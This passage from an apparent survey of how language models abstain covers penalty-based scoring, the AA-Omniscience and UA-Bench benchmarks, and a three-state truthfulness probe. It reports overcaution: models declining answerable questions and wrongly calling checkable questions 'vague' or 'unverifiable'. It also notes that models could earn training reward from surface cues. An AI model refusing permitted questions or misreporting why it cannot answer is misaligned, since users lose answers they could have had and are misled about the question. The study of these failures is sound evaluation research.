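GPT-4's abstentions were better than random ones, which would have lost 4.3 correct verdicts for each error avoided. Pelrine and colleagues defended the trade by arguing that wrong verdicts do more harm, and the calculation shows how much more harm they must do to justify it.

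The last column shows that an unbalanced test can reward blind guessing. A program that always answers "false" beats forced GPT-4 at every penalty, because it has more right verdicts and fewer wrong ones. It also beats GPT-4 with the option to abstain until L reaches somewhere between 3.2 and 3.8. A penalty discourages guesses that are likely to be wrong, but a blind "false" is likely to match the label on LIAR-New.

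The break-even penalty also depends on the kind of statement. On Possible statements, which give enough context, GPT-4 gave about 203 fewer right verdicts and made about 45 fewer errors when it had the option to abstain, so the option raises its score only if the penalty is above about 4.5. On Impossible statements, which nobody could judge, the break-even penalty is about 1.6. It should be lower for these statements, but at a penalty of 1 GPT-4 would still have scored higher by guessing.

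### What a single penalty cannot distinguish

The rule counts a match on an Impossible statement as a right answer but scores every abstention 0. A model that abstains because the statement doesn't name the senator gets the same score as one that abstains because it has never encountered Bissau. Declining to say whether Paris is in France also scores 0.

A rule that separates these cases needs to know whether the statement can be judged, and it needs two ways of declining.

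| Reply | Single penalty, any statement | Two-column rule: statement can be judged | Two-column rule: context is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict that matches the reference label | 1 | 1 | −L |
| Verdict that doesn't match | −L | −L | −L |
| "The statement lacks context" | 0 | −L | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the three-class rule from the earlier example, with "I don't know" as the abstention. A wrong claim that context is missing must lose points. Otherwise, "the statement lacks context" would always score at least as well as "I don't know", since it might earn a point, and the rule would never favor admitting ignorance.

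Under this rule, a model that replies "false" to the claim about the senator loses L points even if PolitiFact also rated the claim false. That is right when the aim is to test whether the model notices that the name is missing, because the same reply would be wrong for a different senator. The penalty is harsh when the aim is to predict PolitiFact's ratings, since a guess based on what usually appears there is then useful. A fair exception is a verdict that states its assumption. For example, GPT-4 took the claim about 63 million abortions a year to be about the United States, and a reply of "false, if this means the United States" would let the reader check that assumption.

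LIAR-New's labels are enough to test this rule. When GPT-4 was forced to give a verdict, it got about 1,250 judgeable statements right and 230 wrong, counting Hard statements as judgeable. It also gave up to 449 verdicts on Impossible statements. If each wrong verdict and each verdict on an Impossible statement loses L points, its score is about 1,250 − 680L. Its score with the 0.5 option depends on what 0.5 means, since the prompt allowed that answer for either reason.

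| Reading of GPT-4's 0.5 | Score with the option | Beats forced choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Always "I don't know" | 815 − 210L | L > 0.9 |
| Always "the statement lacks context" | 1,120 − 810L | Never |
| "Lacks context" on Impossible statements, "I don't know" on the rest | 1,120 − 210L | L > 0.3 |

The same 906 replies can be read in three ways: abstaining beats guessing at a modest penalty, never beats it, or beats it at almost any penalty. The third reading is the most generous possible and assumes what should be tested. The second is severe, partly because it counts all 352 abstentions on Hard statements as mistakes, although those statements do lack important context.

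Dropping the Impossible statements, as *CAMOUFLAGE* does, would raise the break-even penalty under the single-penalty rule from 2.2 to about 2.6, because the most clearly correct abstentions would no longer count.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve covers every threshold, whereas a penalty tests only one at a time. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts a model's verdicts from most to least confident, then includes a few more at a time until none are left, recording coverage and risk (1 minus selective accuracy) at each step.

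Take ten verdicts in order of confidence, of which the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong.

| Verdicts kept | Coverage | Risk | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 60% | 17% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 80% | 25% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 6 | 2 | −6 |

A higher penalty means the model should stop at lower coverage. The last two verdicts do no harm when there is no penalty, but with a penalty of 3, the model should give only the first three.

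Selective accuracy should be reported with coverage, since the same model can be 100% accurate at 30% coverage and 60% accurate at full coverage. Two models can be compared fairly at the same coverage, or by their whole curves of error rate against coverage. If one curve lies below the other everywhere, that model makes fewer errors at any coverage. If the curves cross, the better model depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Some researchers reduce the curve to the area under it, but this gives weight to coverage levels that nobody would use.

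A curve measures discrimination, while scoring well under a stated penalty also requires calibration. The overconfident model described earlier states 0.9 on its 60 right answers and 0.8 on its 40 wrong ones. Its curve is ideal because all the right answers come first. But with a stated penalty of 3, both confidence levels are above the threshold of 0.75, so the model answers everything and scores 60 − 120 = −60. An evaluator who had seen the curve could set the cut-off at 0.85 and raise the score to 60.

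GPT-4's results on LIAR-New give two points: a risk of 18.8% at full coverage and 7.7% at 53%. They don't strictly lie on a single curve, because they come from different prompts and GPT-4 may have changed some verdicts as well as withholding others. A real curve would have required a confidence score for every verdict.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a prominent knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which models faced 6,000 questions on fields such as law, health and software, with no search tools. The prompt told them to answer only if confident and that abstaining was better than being wrong. This is only partly an open rubric, because the prompt didn't give the size of the penalty.

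Another language model graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" would be partially correct. The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

This is the rule with L = 1, and partial answers count the same as abstentions. The questions have free-text answers, so a penalty of 1 deters blind guesses, which it would not do on a true-or-false test.

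Abstentions on this test should mostly reflect knowledge gaps, because its makers tried to fix or remove questions that lacked context. An automated process changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and deleted questions it couldn't repair. If an ambiguous question remained, a request for more context would count as "not attempted", as on SimpleQA.

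In November 2025 only three of 36 models scored above 0, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. By late 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version, from October 2026, removed questions most models had mastered. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions were almost the same, so there is little sign that models had learned the published answers.

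Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The figures below for Gemini 4 Carbon are derived from its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%. The last two columns assume that the models would give the same answers under a higher penalty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
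| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | about 45 | about 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 2 | about −130 |

Fable 5.1 would lead if the penalty were below about 0.5. Gemini 4 Carbon would keep a positive score even at L = 9, which none of the four models in the SimpleQA experiment did without the consistency check. The questions and prompts differ, so this is only a rough sign of progress, but a selective accuracy of about 93% on hard questions is much higher than any in the 2025 results.

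The "hallucination rate" on this leaderboard has an unusual definition, and readers can easily misinterpret it. It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct:

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This rate estimates how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't know, which is different from how often its answers are wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and an accuracy of 16%, while GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. By these figures, Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving partial answers aside, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong and 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku declined far more often, but when either model did answer, the user had about the same chance of getting a wrong answer.

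A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the previous version of the leaderboard. It is a very small model that could probably answer few of the questions correctly. On the current version, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

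Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the test in an overall index of model ability, but instead of the net score it uses accuracy, with a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. Under this weighting, a model can lower its contribution to the index by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model like Fable 5.1 gets 680 of 1,000 questions right and 220 wrong, and declines 100. If it now answers 10 of those 100 correctly, its accuracy rises from 68% to 69%. But the number of responses that aren't correct falls from 320 to 310, so its hallucination rate rises from 68.8% to 71.0%. Its contribution to the index falls very slightly, although it has given no new wrong answers. The net score would have risen by one point.

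### Who decides what an error costs?

The objection that nobody can say what the penalty L should be applies as much to ordinary accuracy, which sets L at 0 and so assumes that a confident error is no worse than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues agree that the harm of an error depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. They regard a fixed penalty of 1 as better than none, but not right for every use.

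Evaluators can make the choice of penalty less arbitrary by reporting results for several penalties, or the break-even penalty at which two models swap ranks. A result such as "GPT-4 does better with the 0.5 option if L is above 2.2" is useful to readers however heavily they think errors should be penalized. L may be 10 for a fact-checking tool that labels posts automatically, and well below 1 for a tool that suggests posts for a human to check.

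Calling a true warning about a medicine false may be worse than calling a false warning true. Chow's reasoning still works if each kind of error has its own penalty, since the model can compare the expected score of every reply, but the simple threshold t no longer describes when to abstain.

### Winning by saying nothing

The other main objection is that penalties encourage models to abstain too much. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among their 36 models. In practice, the model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%. By late 2026, top scores were around 50, so a model that always abstained would score far below the leaders.

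Excessive caution lowers a model's score under the threshold rule. A model that is 90% likely to be right and abstains at L = 1 gives up 0.8 points on average. This loss is easy to miss because the score is only a total. A score of 20 could come from a model that answers 20% of the questions and gets them all right, or from one that answers everything and gets 60% right. The first model might have been able to answer many more questions correctly.

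Asking the same questions with a stated penalty of 0 can help show whether a model abstained because it didn't know the answers or because it was too cautious, since the instructions then give it no reason to hold back. GPT-5-mini had declined to answer 63% of the questions before, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points when the penalty was 0. A rise of 40 points would have meant that most of the earlier abstentions were due to excess caution. The comparison is less informative for true-or-false statements, because a model could get at least half of the ones it had skipped right by always guessing the more common label. An evaluator would have to subtract the gains possible from such guessing before crediting the model with hidden knowledge.

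## Testing whether a model knows why it cannot answer

A scoring rule that treats "the statement lacks context" and "I don't know" differently is useful only if models can tell which reply applies. Uncertainty attribution means saying whether an abstention is due to missing context or a knowledge gap. In April 2026 Ren and colleagues published UA-Bench, which tests this ability with questions. A model can answer, reply "data uncertain" if the question is ambiguous or lacks information, or reply "model uncertain" if the question has a definite answer that the model can't reliably produce.

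The reason a model can't answer determines the next step. After "data uncertain", a system can ask the user for the missing detail, and after "model uncertain", it can search, run a calculation or pass the question to a stronger model. The wrong label wastes that step. For example, if the model doesn't know where Bissau is, the user can't help by rephrasing the question. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the boundary is less clear for agents, because an agent can sometimes resolve conflicting search results by checking another source.

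### How UA-Bench assigns its labels

Ren and colleagues took more than 3,500 questions from six existing datasets. They gave models only the text of each question, with no search or other tools.

| Type of task | Questions with a definite answer | Questions whose reference label is "data uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | GAIA, and 1,000 questions from MuSiQue; both require combining several facts | SelfAware, such as "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" |
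| Reasoning | OlympiadBench, with olympiad-level maths problems | GSM8K-MiP and MATH-MiP, with maths problems that lack a necessary condition |

Whether "model uncertain" is the right reply depends on the model. It is right when a question has a definite answer but the model gets it wrong or declines to answer. The right reply to the same olympiad problem can therefore be an answer for one model and "model uncertain" for another. The fixed labels in AbstentionBench don't allow for this.

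The prompt tells the model to reason step by step, to answer only if it is very confident, and to put one final decision in a box. A program reads the label from the box, and GPT-4o mini judges only whether an attempted answer matches the reference. When the researchers checked 100 outputs from three models by hand, they found that the program read every label correctly and GPT-4o mini made one mistake. But the program also counts "I don't know" as "model uncertain", so a vague refusal can be scored as a correct attribution.

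### Two F1 scores

UA-Bench has an F1 score for each reason to abstain. Let N be the number of questions whose reference label is "data uncertain", and M the number of answerable questions on which the model failed. For "data uncertain", let TP be the number of the N questions that the model gave this label, and FP the number of its M failures that it gave the same label. Then

precision = (TP / N) / (TP / N + FP / M)

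recall = TP / N

F1 combines precision and recall in the same way as for LIAR-New. For the "model uncertain" score, TP is the number of the M failures labelled "model uncertain", FP is the number of the N questions with that label, and N and M swap places in the formulas.

Here is an invented model with N = 200 and M = 100.

| | Replied "data uncertain" | Replied "model uncertain" | Gave an answer |
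|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions that lack information | 140 | 20 | 40 |
| 100 failures on answerable questions | 50 | 30 | 20 |

For "data uncertain", precision is 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.50) = 58.3% and recall is 70%, so F1 is 63.6. For "model uncertain", precision is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75% and recall is 30%, so F1 is 42.9. Dividing by N and M corrects for the different sizes of the two sets. With raw counts, the precision of "data uncertain" would be 140/190, or 73.7%, because the set of questions that lack information is twice as large as the other set.

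If the model had replied "model uncertain" to the 50 answerable questions that it called "data uncertain", its F1 scores would have risen to 82.4 and 84.2. Its abstention rate would have stayed the same, because it would still have declined 80 of the 100 answerable questions it failed. An evaluator who counted only abstentions would therefore miss the 50 times the model wrongly attributed its uncertainty to the question.

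Two simple baselines help in interpreting the scores. A program that always replies "data uncertain" has 100% recall and 50% precision for that label, so its F1 is 66.7 for that label and 0 for the other. A program that picks between the labels at random has an F1 of about 50 for both.

### What 18 models did

The table shows some of the results. Accuracy is for questions with a definite answer, and "data" and "model" are the two F1 scores.

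| Model | Knowledge: accuracy | Data | Model | Reasoning: accuracy | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 38.1 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 89.8 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini (thinking) | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 76.6 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 53.9 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
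| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 80.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that many models are reasonably good at recognising flawed questions but much worse at recognising their own limits. The claim about models' own limits is well supported on knowledge tasks. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy on these tasks, but its F1 for "model uncertain" was only 29.0. The formulas imply that it gave this label to between 17% and 24% of the answerable questions it failed. The claim about flawed questions has weaker support, because Qwen3-8B's scores of 69.8 and 4.0 are close to those of a program that always replies "data uncertain".

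A low F1 for "model uncertain" also doesn't show what the model did instead. It may have said the question was at fault, or it may have made a confident error. Publishing the full counts for every model, as in the invented example, would show how often each happened.

The largest drop came from turning on thinking, which is Ren and colleagues' term for a model's reasoning mode. On reasoning tasks, Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 78.9% to 80.0%, but its F1 for "model uncertain" fell from 84.8 to 0.0. The share of failed problems to which it gave that label fell from at least 74% to zero. Four smaller Qwen3 models also scored lower on reasoning tasks with thinking, but three of them scored higher on knowledge tasks. GPT-5 mini, which also uses thinking, had the highest score for "model uncertain" on reasoning tasks, so thinking doesn't always prevent a model from using the label correctly.

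Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning training makes a model more likely to assume a solution exists, and more likely to blame the question when it fails to find one. These tendencies conflict, since a model that is sure a solution exists should be more likely to give a wrong answer than to call the problem flawed. Either behaviour could produce a score of 0.0. Some of the drop may also come from responses that never reached a readable decision. Qwen3-4B got 72.3% of the olympiad problems right without thinking and only 35.5% with it, which is surprising for a mode designed for such problems.

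Comparisons between models also need care, because each model is scored on its own failures. Gemini 3 Flash failed about a tenth of the olympiad problems, and GPT-4o failed more than 60%. Gemini's failures may include a larger share of problems that looked solvable until the last step. Caution also raises the score. If a model replies "model uncertain" to a question it could have answered, the question is added to its failures and the reply counts as a correct attribution. The missed answer lowers only the figure in the accuracy column.

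### Declining as often, for a stated reason

To check whether asking for a reason changes how often a model abstains, Ren and colleagues compared the attribution prompt with one that offered only "I don't know" and one that asked for an answer without mentioning abstention. Accuracy on knowledge questions was highest when the prompt didn't mention abstention, and similar under the other two prompts. Accuracy on reasoning tasks hardly changed. For two models tested on GAIA, the share of "I don't know" replies was close to the combined share of "data uncertain" and "model uncertain".

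The number of questions declined was similar whether or not the prompt asked for a reason, which suggests that an evaluator can ask for one without making the model much more or less cautious. The researchers infer that asking doesn't change which questions a model declines, but similar totals don't establish that, since a model could decline a different 60 questions under each prompt.

### Blaming the wrong thing

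Ren and colleagues read through errors and found that models confused the two reasons in both directions. In one maths problem, Marissa makes ¾ as many pounds of chocolates in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and the task is to find how much they make together in 12 hours. If Ruiz makes r pounds an hour, Marissa makes 1.5r, and together they make 12 × 2.5r = 30r pounds. The problem doesn't give r, so even a perfect solver couldn't produce a number. Models often introduced symbols like r, got stuck and replied "model uncertain". A system that followed that label would send the problem to a stronger model, which wouldn't have r either.

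Another question asks which phrase was removed when somebody deleted a joke from Wikipedia's "Dragon" page on a leap day before 2008. It has a definite answer. Wikipedia started in 2001, so the date must be 29 February 2004, and anyone can check the page's edit history. Models that didn't know the phrase often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable".

Unlike not knowing the phrase, this mistake is a false claim about the question, and a user who believes it may give up on a search that would have taken minutes. In a fact-checking tool, the same mistake would label a checkable claim as uncheckable. It is easy to miss because the model was right to decline the question and only its reason was wrong.

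Telling models to look harder for flaws can make this worse. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that a model told to check the premises of questions challenged sound and false premises alike, with 57% false challenges.

### Rewarding the right reason

Ren and colleagues also tried to train models to attribute their uncertainty correctly. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earn more. The 5,000 training items all came from maths problems with known answers:

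- 2,852 were original problems, and the right response was the answer.
- 554 were versions with a crucial piece of information removed, and the right response was "data uncertain".
- 1,594 were much harder versions, for example with ranges up to a million or answers to many decimal places, and the right response was "model uncertain".

GPT-5 mini wrote the new versions, and GPT-4o mini checked whether each had a unique answer. The correct response earned +1, an incorrect "model uncertain" earned 0, and any other incorrect response earned −1.

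For the original problems, these rewards set an error penalty of 1, so answering has the higher expected reward when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The rewards also discourage the model from blaming the question, because wrongly replying "data uncertain" loses a point and wrongly replying "model uncertain" never does. On this training set, always replying "data uncertain" would average −0.78 per item, while always replying "model uncertain" would average +0.32.

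The next table gives the F1 scores for "model uncertain" before and after training, along with accuracy on reasoning tasks.

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Accuracy on reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (without thinking) | 7.6 → 20.7 | 23.3 → 53.5 | 72.3% → 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (with thinking) | 35.6 → 54.1 | 18.7 → 60.8 | 77.7% → 77.9% |

Scores for "data uncertain" rose by 10 to 19 points for Qwen3-8B and barely changed for Qwen3-4B. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on answerable problems, its "data uncertain" score on reasoning tasks fell from 68.6 to 21.4. Ordinary maths training can therefore make a model worse at identifying why it cannot answer, even though its accuracy stays the same.

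The gains on knowledge questions are notable because the training contained only maths, but they are modest for Qwen3-4B. Calculated from the formulas, the share of its failed knowledge questions that it labelled "model uncertain" rose from about 4–6% to 12–17%. In more than four out of five of these cases, it still answered wrongly or attributed the failure to the question.

The training labels also differ from the benchmark's definition of "model uncertain". UA-Bench bases that label on each model's own failures, but the training data gives it to every problem in the harder set. Ren and colleagues checked that each of these problems had a unique answer, but not that Qwen3 failed to solve it. A model could earn the reward by noticing huge ranges or demands for many decimal places, without assessing its own ability. GPT-4o mini was also an odd choice of checker, since it scored only 8.0 for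 "model uncertain" on reasoning tasks. The researchers acknowledge that automated rewriting adds noise to the labels.

*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, by an overlapping group of researchers, tested a related method. They trained models on answerable problems, problems with missing information and problems with false premises, then measured abstention on AbstentionBench. A 4-billion-parameter model had an abstention F1 of 74.9 when the prompt invited it to abstain and 62.3 when it didn't. The researchers take this drop as a sign that the model had mostly learned to follow the prompt. But without the abstention training, the same model scored lower under both prompts, and its score fell further, from 72.5 to 58.6. These scores count only whether the model abstained, so the study doesn't show whether it gave the right reasons.

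### Where the labels break down

Ren and colleagues treat the two kinds of uncertainty as mutually exclusive and leave out mixed cases, though they acknowledge that these occur in practice. Suppose a user asks, "Is the senator's home town larger than Bissau?" A model may need to ask who the senator is and also look up Bissau's population, but either label alone would lead to only one of these steps. Letting models choose both labels would fix this, but it would not help in cases where a model may know too little about a subject to see that a question about it is incomplete.

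"Data uncertain" also includes questions that no extra context would settle. The question about people who are born deaf has this label because experiences differ and, in the researchers' view, no single objective answer exists. Before training, a model replied "model uncertain" and gave a lack of empirical data as the reason. The researchers count this as a mistake, but the reply is defensible because people who are born deaf can describe their thoughts and scientists can study them. Asking the user for clarification wouldn't help much with this question. All the "data uncertain" questions in the knowledge tasks come from SelfAware, so those scores are weak evidence of whether a model would notice that a senator's name is missing. The maths problems with missing conditions test this more directly.

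Some of the "answerable" questions in UA-Bench may lack necessary context. Some questions in *GAIA* (2023) come with a file, and one begins by mentioning an attached Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales. UA-Bench gives models only the text, and Ren and colleagues describe no step that removes such questions. Without the file, "data uncertain" is the right reply, but the scoring would treat it as a model mistaking its own ignorance for a problem with the question.

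A model might also pick the right label from the style of a question. Wagner trained a simple classifier on the words in SelfAware's questions, and it separated the answerable from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.87. UA-Bench may make this easier by combining SelfAware's unanswerable questions with answerable ones from other datasets. In the reasoning tasks, the answerable problems are at olympiad level, while many of those with missing conditions are school exercises, so a model could do well by treating easy-looking problems as incomplete. On CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions, some of which rest on false assumptions, Wagner's word classifier reached only 0.59. Pairs of questions that differ only in the missing detail would be an even better test.

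A model can also fail for reasons other than a knowledge gap. If random word choice leads it to name the wrong voice actor, as Taparia and colleagues observed, the correct reply under UA-Bench would be "model uncertain". Asking each question several times would help separate such slips from real gaps.

The three outputs also don't allow for a partial answer. "30 times whatever Ruiz makes in an hour" is a correct and useful reply to the chocolate problem, but UA-Bench's program would classify it as an attempted answer. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) instead trains models to respond to a missing premise by asking for it, giving a conditional answer or abstaining.

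*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) argues that a model that answers without enough information has answered a different question from the one the user asked, and disputes that failed abstention is mainly about knowledge gaps. This description fits well when a model silently assumes Ruiz makes one pound an hour and replies "30 pounds". It fits the Bissau question less well, because a model can understand the question fully and still not know which country the city is in.

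### Knowing when to decline and knowing why

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used a different design and also found that declining and giving the right reason are separate skills. It took questions and supporting passages that leading models could handle, then edited them to introduce one of six flaws, such as ambiguity, contradiction or missing information. Some edits were mild enough that a model should still have answered. Because the questions to answer and the questions to decline come from the same originals, it is harder for a model to succeed by recognising a dataset's style.

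On the short-answer version of RefusalBench, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the flawed questions, but it also declined more than 60% of the questions it should have answered and correctly identified the flaw only 54.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, declining with the correct reason 73.0% of the time, but this fell to 36.1% on questions with several documents. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning improved the results. RefusalBench tests whether a model can identify what is wrong with its input, but it has no code for a knowledge gap, so it doesn't test whether the model can tell a flawed input from its own ignorance.

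A confidence score can't easily replace a stated reason. Wagner measured the confidence of five open models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, on SelfAware. For one of them, Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for answers to unanswerable questions. A cut-off at 0.3 would remove many wrong answers and many answers to unanswerable questions, but it wouldn't distinguish between them. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues instead have another model infer the cause of uncertainty from how several answers to the same question disagree. For the senator question, each answer might be about a different person, while for the Bissau question, the answers might name different countries.

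These results come mostly from open questions, and models may do worse on true-or-false statements. *TRAPSBench* (2026), which tests models on videos, suggests that models are less likely to abstain when there are only a few possible answers, such as yes or no, because a guess seems low-risk. It also found that models detected a problem much more readily when the question's wording revealed it, for example by mentioning triangles that weren't in the video, than when the video didn't show enough to answer. The wording of "The senator said the earth is flat" doesn't reveal that context is missing.

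A correct label on a test also doesn't guarantee the right behaviour in use. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely asked for clarification when simply given the question. A wrong answer can also hide that a model detected the problem, as in Liu and colleagues' study. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between detecting missing information and abstaining, but didn't close it. Because UA-Bench scores only the boxed answer, a model that detected that r was missing and then invented a value gets the same mark as one that never detected it.

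## Looking for a third state inside the model

A model can detect that something is wrong with a statement and still reply "false". Researchers can look for what it detected in its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They can train a small classifier, called a truthfulness probe, on these activations to predict whether the model represents a statement as true. Outsiders can do this only with open models, because companies don't release the activations of closed ones.

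### Why a two-way probe has to pick a side

Most truthfulness probes are linear. If h is the list of activations for one token, the probe computes

score = h · θ + β

where θ is a direction in the space of activations and β is a constant. In the simplest version, the mean-difference probe, θ points from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. A positive score means "true" and a negative one "false".

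Every statement gets a score, even if it is about something the model never encountered in training, and any score other than 0 puts the statement on the true or false side. The training data included only true and false statements, so it doesn't determine which side an unknown statement will fall on or how far from 0. The score may be near 0, but an odd name could also shift the activations a long way along θ. Treating scores near 0 as "don't know" helps only in the first case.

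### "Neither" as a lack of support

In their study of this problem, accepted at the language-processing conference EMNLP 2026, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define three states by how strongly a model's internal knowledge K supports a statement S and its negation:

- S is true for the model if P(S | K) ≥ ζ.
- S is false for the model if P(not S | K) ≥ ξ.
- S is neither if both probabilities are below their thresholds.

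Suppose both thresholds are 0.8. A model that assigns a probability of 0.4 to "The city of Bissau is in Congo" and 0.6 to its negation is in the third state. Another model that assigns 0.95 to the negation represents the same sentence as false. Whether a sentence counts as "neither" therefore depends on the model, as with UA-Bench's "model uncertain". But the claim about the unnamed senator can also leave both probabilities below 0.8, so "neither" covers both missing context and gaps in the model's knowledge.

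Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject three assumptions behind earlier probes. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single axis, so a lack of support for a statement counts as support for its negation. Another is that human labels show what the model has learned. This assumption is wrong for the Bissau sentence if the model never encountered the city.

They also reject the assumption that the last token carries the whole signal. In one example, a mean-difference probe correctly classified a statement as false at its full stop, then as true, with a score of 0.95, at the question mark that ended the surrounding prompt.

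### How sAwMIL works

Their own probe is called sAwMIL, short for "sparse-aware multiple-instance learning". It works in five steps:

1. The activations of all the tokens in a statement go in together as a "bag". To build the classifier for "true", the researchers assume that each true statement has at least one token carrying the signal, and that false and "neither" statements have none. A support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between two groups, then gives every token a score.
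2. The method keeps only the highest-scoring tokens, and only if they come from the part of the sentence that settles its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", that part is "Latvia".
3. A second SVM learns to separate these selected tokens from all the others.
4. The researchers repeat the first three steps for "false" and "neither". They then rescale the three classifiers' scores to z₁, z₂ and z₃, and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1, with pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)).
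5. Conformal prediction turns the probabilities into a set of labels that remain plausible.

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set, which consists of labelled statements that the researchers kept out of training. For each one, it computes how poorly the correct label fits:

misfit = (1 − margin) / 2

The margin is the label's probability minus the highest probability among the other labels. Suppose nine calibration statements have misfits ranging from 0.02 to 0.55. A label for a new statement stays in the set if its misfit is no higher than 0.55. If the new statement is of the same kind as those nine, its correct label has at most a one in ten chance of having the largest misfit of all ten. The set therefore contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, the level that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad chose.

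The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Statement | Probability of true / false / neither | Misfit of true / false / neither | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city of Riga is in Latvia" | 0.90 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.92 / 0.93 | True |
| "The city of Bissau is in Congo" | 0.44 / 0.48 / 0.08 | 0.52 / 0.48 / 0.70 | True and false |
| "The city of Staakess is in Marbate" | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.92 | 0.95 / 0.93 / 0.07 | Neither |

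The probe abstains when the set has more than one label, as for Bissau, or no label. An abstention means the probe can't choose a label, whereas "neither" is a positive finding about the model. This distinction removes some of the ambiguity of a score of 0.5.

With this measure of misfit, an empty set shows only that the top two labels have probabilities that are too close. The most probable label never has a misfit above 0.5, so the set can be empty only if the cut-off is below 0.5 and the margin is small. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe an empty set as a sign that a statement is too unusual to classify, but a very strange statement that gets a probability of 0.99 for one label would still get a confident prediction.

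The 90% guarantee is also an average over statements like those in the calibration set. It doesn't apply to a new kind of statement, such as one about an unnamed senator.

### Cities that do not exist

The researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on three datasets about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. About half of the statements contain "not". Since nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models learned in training, the researchers invented names for the "neither" statements, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program built the names from letter sequences common in real ones, and the researchers discarded any they found in databases or a Google search, which left 219 of the 500 invented city names.

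The table shows how four methods classified the statements about invented cities for Google's Gemma 2 9B and its chat version. TTPD is a two-way probe that also accounts for whether a statement is negated. The researchers added conformal prediction to the two-way probes and counted a statement as "neither" if the resulting set didn't contain exactly one label.

| Method | Base model: true / false / neither | Chat version: true / false / neither |
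|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference probe | 7% / 66% / 27% | 79% / 19% / 2% |
| TTPD | 0% / 100% / 0% | 98% / 2% / 1% |
| sAwMIL | 0% / 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% / 98% |
| Asking the model | 5% / 0% / 93% | 6% / 45% / 49% |

TTPD classified nearly all the statements as false for the base model and as true for the other version. Half of the statements are negated, so for the base model it classified both "Staakess is in Marbate" and "Staakess is not in Marbate" as false. These classifications can't reflect anything the model had learned about the cities.

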